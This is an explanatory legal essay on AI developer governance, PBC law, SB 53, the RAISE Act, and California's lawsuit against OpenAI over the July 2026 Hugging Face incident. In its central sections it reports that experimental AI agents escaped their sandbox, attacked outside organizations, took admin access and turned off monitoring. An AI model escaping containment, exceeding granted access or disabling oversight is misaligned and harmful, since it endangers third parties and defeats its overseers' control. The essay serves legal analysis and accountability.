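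Fortune (2026) reports on *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about bodies that can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission. Only three companies are known to have set one up: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The independent board of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever, the company's owner at the time, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. The sample is tiny, but both cases suggest that such a body's legal powers may not be enough when the owners or the staff refuse to cooperate. Anthropic's Trust has not yet been through a public dispute of that kind.

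### How xAI gave up its public purpose

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had ended that status by 9 May 2024. At the time of the change, Musk was pursuing his first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. He later withdrew that suit. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, is an ordinary company.

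xAI did not need an attorney general's approval to drop its promise to pursue a public benefit, and the public did not learn of the decision for more than a year. The company kept everything it owned because it had not dedicated its property to that purpose. OpenAI's charity had, so OpenAI could not end the charity's control as easily.

Delaware has made its version of the public benefit corporation (PBC) easier to leave. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) included a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, and a company then needed the approval of two-thirds of its stock to drop its public benefit. The legislature removed that rule in 2020. A PBC can now normally drop its purpose with the approval of its board and a majority of its voting stock, as with any other change to its certificate. The 2020 change also made it easier to become a PBC,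 and Veeva converted the following year.

OpenAI and Anthropic have protections that xAI lacked, but these come from each company's own governance arrangements. OpenAI Group cannot rewrite its mission without the Foundation's approval. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to carry an ordinary stockholder resolution, but the board would have to approve a change to the mission first, and the Trust elects most of the board. Employees might also have a vote through their Class E shares. If someone else acquired the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's public benefit provisions, according to KSL.

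One rule in the current statute, section 363, protects charities by barring a nonprofit corporation without stockholders from merging with a PBC. The Foundation therefore could not merge into OpenAI Group.

### Weak duty, useful shield

Critics of the PBC have good reason to call its duties nearly unenforceable, since so few people can sue and the test for directors is so lenient. Fried argues that becoming a PBC did not solve OpenAI's underlying governance problem.

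Supporters reply that the form is valuable because it lets directors openly cite a public purpose as a reason for their decisions. In 2010 Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising company craigslist, whose controlling owners wanted to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court held that directors of an ordinary for-profit company could not openly put such a culture ahead of stockholders' wealth. A PBC's directors could give a similar reason without admitting to a breach of duty.

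Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's high offer even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the platform, because refusing would have violated their duties to stockholders. Directors of a PBC could also have considered the public. This legal protection for directors would matter most if an AI developer received a generous offer from a buyer who planned to abandon its safety work.

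The legal protection that a public benefit corporation (PBC) gives its directors matters less in everyday decisions. The directors of an ordinary company can usually delay a dangerous model too, by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business, and courts would defer to them. The protection also covers PBC directors who choose speed. Whether a board puts safety first or takes large risks to stay ahead, it can say that it balanced the competing interests, and a court would probably accept that.

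Both views are therefore right about the statute, which allows directors to put safety first but rarely requires it. The statute also doesn't protect directors from being voted out, even if they win every lawsuit, so the people who elect the board (the stockholders, at an ordinary PBC) have more influence over safety than the balancing duty does.

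## Suing over misleading safety promises and public danger

Under public benefit corporation (PBC) law, a state can do almost nothing about a company that weighs safety badly. Consumer-protection and nuisance laws give it more power, and they apply to charities, PBCs and ordinary companies. The state must show that an organization misled or endangered people, but not that anyone betrayed a mission. Bonta brought claims under both kinds of law against the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026.

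### What a state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it violates almost any other law, so the state can use the statute to enforce other laws, such as the ban on breaking into computers. Judges disagree about the test for unfairness, but many weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.

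A fraudulent practice under this law is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud. The attorney general has to show that:

- the company made a statement, or left out a fact, as part of its business
- this was likely to deceive a reasonable member of the audience
- the subject was important enough to affect people's decisions

He doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that anyone believed it, or that anyone lost money. Since California's voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property.

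A public nuisance is a condition that harms or obstructs a whole community. To win, the state has to show that:

- the defendant created the condition or helped to create it
- the condition damages health or interferes with people's use of their property or enjoyment of their lives
- it affects a community or a considerable number of people at the same time
- the interference is substantial, and unreasonable given the usefulness of the activity
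- the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it

California has used nuisance law against a new and profitable technology before. In *People v. Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company* (1884), the attorney general sued a company that blasted gold out of hillsides with jets of water and dumped the debris in a river. The debris raised the riverbed and threatened farms and towns downstream with floods. The California Supreme Court agreed that the company had to stop dumping debris, although mining itself was legal and valuable.

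California Attorney General Bonta's office similarly argues in its press release about the lawsuit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

### The attack on Hugging Face

The lawsuit centres on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

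In a report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. It said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter restrictions on internet access and additional monitoring.

The known damage was small for an attack by hundreds of agents. The attack is more useful to the state as evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than as evidence of harm, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

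### California's complaint

The California Department of Justice argues in its complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the state says the company deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting with new models.

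The deception claim depends on a difference between what OpenAI said and what it did. The table gives the state's account of both, which OpenAI has not accepted.

| Subject | What OpenAI told the public | What the state says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
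| Containment | Its test environments were secure enough to keep models from causing real damage | Agents reached the public internet and attacked other organizations |
| Monitoring | It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim |
| Safeguards | It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that safeguards were inadequate |
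| Other incidents | It disclosed 27 losses of control | It admitted more than 80 to investigators |

The last row may be the most important, because it suggests that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. California says OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases of health information, and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. But the figure of 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without a list. Some may have been as serious as the July attack, while others may have lasted seconds and harmed nobody.

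The state blames OpenAI's refusal to supply details. It alleges that OpenAI would not describe "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, and that the private material it handed over consisted of redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. OpenAI could have good reasons to redact some of this, since a detailed account of an intrusion might help other attackers, but that risk would not explain withholding a basic list of dates and consequences from the attorney general.

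California also cites events after July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These disclosures support the argument that the danger continues, although they also show OpenAI publishing facts damaging to itself.

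#### What California wants

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger. It also wants civil penalties, which punish the defendant and go to the government, along with restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly and any profits from the violations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking damages, which compensate a victim for a loss, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief".

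An order to abate could do the most for safety. It might require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, monitor all of them or pause the most dangerous ones.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI has not conceded any of the claims. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. He also said OpenAI had dealt constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

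Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that its models broke into outside systems during tests. This is a fair criticism of suing only one company, but a weak legal defence, because a practice can be deceptive or dangerous even if competitors do the same. The other incidents might help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably. But if that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to justify telling the public that its test environments were secure.

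Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had appeared by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's response was probably not due before mid-December. OpenAI may first file a demurrer, an argument that a claim would fail even if every alleged fact were true.

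### Why California may have avoided charity law

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials abate a nuisance. The state's introduction to its case does not rely on the memorandum or the Foundation's mission. In October 2025 Bonta announced concessions that would ensure OpenAI prioritized safety. A year later he alleged that the company had repeatedly prioritized growth, but he did not present this as a broken promise to the state.

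Bonta has not publicly explained the choice, but one likely reason is that these claims avoid the business judgment rule. California doesn't have to find out what the Safety and Security Committee knew in June 2026 or show that any director acted in bad faith. It can focus on what OpenAI said and what its agents did.

Unlike the memorandum, the claims also apply directly to OpenAI Group and carry penalties. If the state won, it could use the precedent against Anthropic, Google and Meta, none of which is controlled by a charity.

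How the attorney general's office divides its work may also have played a part. None of the eight lawyers listed under Bonta's name on the complaint signed the office's known letters about OpenAI's restructuring or about Musk's request to sue as a relator, so they may have brought the kind of case they usually bring.

The choice has a drawback for anyone who wants a court to interpret the mission, because California could win everything it asks for without a judge deciding whether the Foundation's directors were faithful to it. In May, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's adherence to the memorandum, Economic Security Project reported, but this lawsuit does not do that. The state could still add a charity claim. California law lets plaintiffs amend a complaint once without the judge's permission before the defendant responds, and judges often allow later changes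 too.

California's complaint quotes a warning that could become useful in a charity case, about an irreversible loss of control. The complaint attributes it to "current and former employees," but it also appears in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board. The Foundation could hardly claim that none of its directors took the danger seriously, though Christiano joined only after the attack.

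### Counting violations at $2,500 each

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, and California wants each defendant to pay separately. The statute does not define a violation, so courts decide what to count in each case. Their choice can change the total from a trivial sum to an enormous one:

- If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the Foundation and OpenAI Group together.
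- If each misleading publication is one violation and the state finds 50 of them, the maximum is $125,000 per defendant.
- If each person who received a misleading statement is one violation and there were a million of them, the maximum is $2.5 billion per defendant.

The numbers of publications and people are only illustrations. Courts have often preferred methods that reflect how many people a company tried to mislead. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the Supreme Court of California counted victims rather than the separate lies each one heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted the hundreds of thousands of communications that the company circulated and set a penalty of $1,250 per violation.

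California would find it harder to count OpenAI's audience than Johnson & Johnson's. Johnson & Johnson sent brochures to doctors and patients, but probably few ChatGPT users have read a document about how OpenAI isolates its tests. The state might count visits to the relevant web pages, or argue that OpenAI's assurances reached customers in other ways. In setting the penalty, the judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the defendant can afford. A constitutional limit on excessive fines also applies.

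A penalty of $400,000 would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. If the judge counts incidents, an injunction would be a far greater threat to OpenAI than the penalty.

### When a safety statement is a factual promise

Courts do not punish companies for puffery, meaning vague boasts that no reasonable person would rely on. "We take safety seriously" is puffery, but "We monitor every test" is a factual claim because someone can check whether every test was monitored. Most of the assurances California describes fall in between. "Robust" monitoring could mean almost anything, but constant oversight should mean that a person or system was always watching.

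The state has promising evidence on that point, since the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the July tests. If OpenAI explicitly told the public that it monitored all such tests, this would be California's strongest claim. But the introduction to the complaint mostly paraphrases OpenAI, and a judge would have to look at the exact words and their context. For instance, a statement about how OpenAI monitors ChatGPT would prove little about what it promised for an unreleased model.

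OpenAI can also argue that it warned the public. California itself says the company has been describing the risks of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and anyone who read those warnings could hardly think the models were harmless. The state's answer is that people can know a substance is dangerous and still believe a company that says it keeps the substance locked up. This seems right, as long as OpenAI's assurances were specific enough to give that impression.

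A company usually has no general duty under consumer law to disclose everything that goes wrong, but a partial account can deceive if it implies that it is complete. If OpenAI presented the 27 disclosed incidents as all the ones it knew about, the omission of more than 50 others would be very damaging to its defense. If it called them examples, or found the rest later, the state's argument would be much weaker.

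OpenAI might claim that free-speech law protects its statements about safety because they contribute to a public debate. Nike tried this defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after a Californian activist sued over its claims that workers in its suppliers' factories were treated fairly. Nike had made the claims in press releases and letters, not advertisements. The Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that the claims were commercial speech, because a business was making factual statements about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the issue, and the parties settled.

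OpenAI's assurances about testing, like Nike's about its factories, concern how the company makes its product. A safety page aimed at business customers would probably count as commercial speech, but a research paper or testimony to lawmakers might not.

Even if California wins its deception claim, OpenAI could comply by promising less, since it can't mislead anyone about test environments it doesn't describe. Its rivals might then promise less too. States can reduce this incentive by requiring developers to publish their safety plans, as California did in SB 53.

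### Whether research is a business practice

OpenAI could argue that consumer law does not apply to laboratory experiments. The Unfair Competition Law covers only business acts and practices. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, no customer was using them, and Hugging Face was not buying anything.

The state has a good answer to the argument about research in OpenAI Group's case. The company tests models in order to sell them, as a carmaker crash-tests cars, and it uses statements about its tests to reassure customers. California's courts also read the statute broadly, and since 1992 it has covered a single business "act" as well as a repeated "practice". The argument about research is more serious if the state relies on the tests themselves rather than on a misleading statement. The state would then have to show that the tests were unfair or broke another law. California's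 computer-crime statute is an obvious candidate, but its main offences require someone to act knowingly, and OpenAI could say that no person at the company knew what the agents were doing.

The Foundation is harder to hold liable. The statute covers corporations and does not exempt charities, so nonprofit status alone is no defence. But in *Emery v. Visa* (2002), the California Court of Appeal held that liability depends on the defendant's own participation in the practice and control over it, not merely on its relationship with the wrongdoer. The Foundation would argue that OpenAI Group ran the tests and wrote most of the safety statements.

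California could reply that the Foundation appoints the company's directors and that its committee can require safety measures. These powers show that the Foundation could have intervened, but *Emery* probably requires more than an unused power. The state would have a stronger case if it found statements that the Foundation itself made, or evidence that the committee approved the July tests. The complaint also names 100 unidentified "Does", a common practice in California that lets the state add people or companies to the case if it later learns what they did.

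### How courts have limited nuisance

Nuisance law is flexible, and courts have often worried that states would use it to regulate whole industries. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for its part in the opioid crisis. The court held that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a legal product, partly because a manufacturer does not control the product after selling it.

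California's courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the California Court of Appeal held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The court still required proof of that knowledge, and it limited the companies' responsibility to homes built before 1951.

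The main objection in Oklahoma does not apply to OpenAI's case. OpenAI had not sold the models to anyone and was running them on its own computers when they attacked, so no customer came between the company and the harm. Its agents were in practice escaping its control, but the case is still closer to the mining company's debris than to a drug that a doctor prescribes.

But California still has to show that the harm was public. Hugging Face is one private company, and an attack on one company normally gives that company its own claim. The state can also point to the other victims and the many people who depend on their services. According to NPR's report, which Barmann quotes, the state also argues that future incidents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". None of the attacks described so far is known to have shut down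 anything of that kind.

The nuisance claim therefore depends on the future danger, which is the hardest part to prove. Judges can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they generally want evidence that the harm is likely, not just possible. OpenAI will presumably say that its new test environments and monitoring have removed the danger. The state can point to the repeated incidents and the agents that turned off monitoring, and argue that nobody should trust the repairs while OpenAI withholds its records. Experts might disagree about how likely another escape is, and the judge would have to choose between them.

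OpenAI can also argue that these tests are useful. Someone has to find out whether a model can hack before the public gets it, and a test with every safeguard switched on could underestimate the danger. This is a strong argument against banning such tests, but a much weaker one for running them without adequate containment or monitoring, which is what California objects to. A judge could accept that the tests are valuable and still order OpenAI to isolate them better.

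At his press conference, Bonta called the law "simple". He compared AI models to cars and toys and said that companies must not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. The rule is sensible, but neither statute contains it in those terms. Either statute would be difficult to use against a careless test that harms nobody, threatens no considerable number of people and contradicts no public statement, unless the test was unfair or broke another law.

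### Other states, private plaintiffs and the Federal Trade Commission

Other states have sued under similar laws, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued in June 2026, accusing OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe", according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida named Altman personally and five OpenAI entities, including the Foundation, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. Eight more states sued in October.

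The chatbot cases concern a product that people use, so the states can present injured customers. California's case needs a less familiar legal theory, because most of the people the state wants to protect have never dealt with OpenAI's experimental models. The chatbot cases may still help settle whether a general assurance of safety counts as a factual promise. Kentucky also has experienced lawyers for its chatbot lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the firm representing the state played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media addiction.

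Alabama's approach is closer to California's. The state's August 2026 subpoena contains 16 requests about the July attack and OpenAI's other tests. The Attorney General asked OpenAI to name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of testing and to produce the documents about those concerns. These records could show whether managers knew that OpenAI's public assurances were wrong. Alabama also asked for records of any notes that models had apparently left for future versions of themselves. Delaware is also investigating.

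Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026, four days before California sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm from systems they neither understand nor reliably control. It quotes the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's amended registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

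This lawsuit addresses Pusateri's complaint about singling out OpenAI, but it is more likely to fail than California's. The nonprofits cannot collect civil penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property themselves. The Supreme Court of California made such a loss easier to show in 2023, when it ruled that an organization could rely on the staff time and money it had spent responding to a practice. The larger difficulty is that the nonprofits want a judge to decide whether five companies may continue to develop frontier AI, which looks more like a job for a legislature. Ordering one company to repair its test environment is a more familiar kind of task for a judge.

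The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, could bring a nationwide deception claim. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the agency can demand documents and testimony before it sues. The Act applies to corporations that operate for their own or their members' profit. It clearly covers OpenAI Group but may not cover the Foundation.

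The FTC can sue some nonprofits. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the US Supreme Court let the agency act against a nonprofit association because it gave substantial economic benefits to its members, who were dentists in business. OpenAI's Foundation has no comparable group of members, so the FTC would probably have to argue that the Foundation was operating for private gain. OpenAI would deny this, since admitting it would also threaten the Foundation's tax exemption. The agency could avoid the dispute by suing only OpenAI Group, which runs the tests.

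The FTC is also less able than California to obtain money. It usually cannot collect civil penalties for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of recovering money for consumers. The FTC could still seek an order against further deception, and could seek penalties if OpenAI broke that order.

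## Statutes that make published safety plans enforceable

A developer can avoid consumer-protection claims by making no safety promises, but California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they don't, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that anyone was deceived or that any director neglected the company's mission.

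Developers write their own plans, which weakens these statutes. Under SB 53, a company with a feeble plan complies as long as it follows it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a national law should also bar companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Foundation is an affiliate of OpenAI Group because it controls the company, but the duties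 fall on whoever trains the models, so California would probably have to bring an SB 53 claim against OpenAI Group.

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

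This is much more specific than the memorandum's requirement of an annual public report. But SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and sets no minimum standard for any of them. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 to check that developers followed their own plans, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them.

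The most important requirement in SB 53 is probably that developers "comply with" their own published safety frameworks. Suppose a framework promises that two outside teams will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and the developer releases a model after only one team has tested it. The developer has broken the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, the developer would have broken only its own policy.

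Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in them. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services separate summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't see those summaries.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

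SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These deadlines apply only to four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
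- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The July 2026 attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the last category could apply. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took this to exclude tests like OpenAI's. The exclusion seems narrower, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the models escaped by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception. OpenAI's later disclosure that agents inside the company could turn off monitoring comes closer to the definition, although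 the state would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk.

OpenAI made the attack public voluntarily. As KQED pointed out, nobody outside the AI companies knows how many similar escapes they have not disclosed. Even a reportable incident might not become public, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

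An incident that a developer does not have to report can still involve a breach of its framework. If OpenAI's published framework promised to isolate or monitor its hacking tests, California could seek a penalty against the company for breaking that promise. It could not do so for a promise made only in an unpublished policy.

### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still face a penalty for not following it.

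The state will often need an employee to tell it what happened. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. The protection does not cover reports to journalists. It also excludes contractors, whom an earlier version of the bill covered, according to a California Legislature analysis.

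An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and pass those concerns to officers and directors at least every quarter. This could matter more at OpenAI than elsewhere because its board overlaps with the Foundation's. Directors who had received a warning this way would find it hard to claim in a charity-law case that nobody had told them.

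Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and legislators reduced that maximum from $10 million. The $1 million maximum is 400 times the one under the Unfair Competition Law, but still trivial for OpenAI. Under both laws, the total would depend on how a judge counted violations.

SB 53's penalty section does not mention injunctions. The attorney general could seek one under the Unfair Competition Law by treating a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. A private plaintiff who had lost money might seek an injunction the same way, but the developer would argue that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

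### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the act closer to SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules.

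| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
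| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

The New York legislature's original bill allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. This is shorter than California's usual deadline, but it helps only if the law counts the event as an incident.

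The larger difference may be that New York's financial regulator can make rules. It could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for legislators, as long as its rules stayed within the act. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to SB 53's main definitions, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that when a model posed a high cybersecurity risk, the framework called for special protections meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had put the model in the high-risk category but,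 according to the Midas Project, did not appear to have added those protections.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI also conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

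The clarification is weak evidence of what the framework meant, because OpenAI released it alongside the model the framework was supposed to govern. If a developer could settle every ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, the duty to comply would hardly constrain it. A judge would probably start with the framework's wording and ask how OpenAI had applied it to earlier models. But the judge might hesitate to penalize a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

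It is not publicly known whether Bonta's office investigated the allegation. That month he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office will need technical staff to judge disputes like this one. The caption of California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI does not cite SB 53.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

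OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In an August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned about a patchwork of state rules and asked California to align its rules with national standards. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California to make SB 53 stricter.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. It defined such an incident as conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not an escape that stayed within OpenAI's own network, such as the one that crashed an internal server on 4 July. In September,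 OpenAI's global affairs chief added that developers should have to notify the victims of such attacks promptly (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in favour of shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI controls company, as saying that expensive rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the rules might be necessary anyway. His concern has limited force while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would become more serious if the state lowered that threshold. Whether the proposals would work also matters more than OpenAI's motives, and they would fill a gap in the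 law.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session. California is not known to have amended SB 53 in 2026, but Newsom signed two related laws. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. In September he also ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules, reviving the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

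The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and widen incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

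None of this was law in early December. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four legislators had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, and "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". If such standards passed, a developer could no longer satisfy the law just by following a weak plan of its own.

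### If a lab deletes a promise

Suppose a lab's framework promises that if a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, the lab will stop training it until outside experts have approved its containment. On 1 March 2027 the lab's managers replace this with a promise to "consider appropriate measures". On 10 March a model gains this hacking ability. The managers consider some measures, decide against them and continue training. They publish the new framework on 31 March.

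If the model had crossed the threshold in February, continuing to train it without the experts' approval would have violated SB 53. After the edit, the same conduct is probably legal. The law requires a developer to publish a material change and a justification for it within 30 days, which the lab did on the last day allowed. The state does not have to approve the change, and the justification does not have to be convincing. For example, the lab could say that its competitors have not made the same promise, if that was the real reason.

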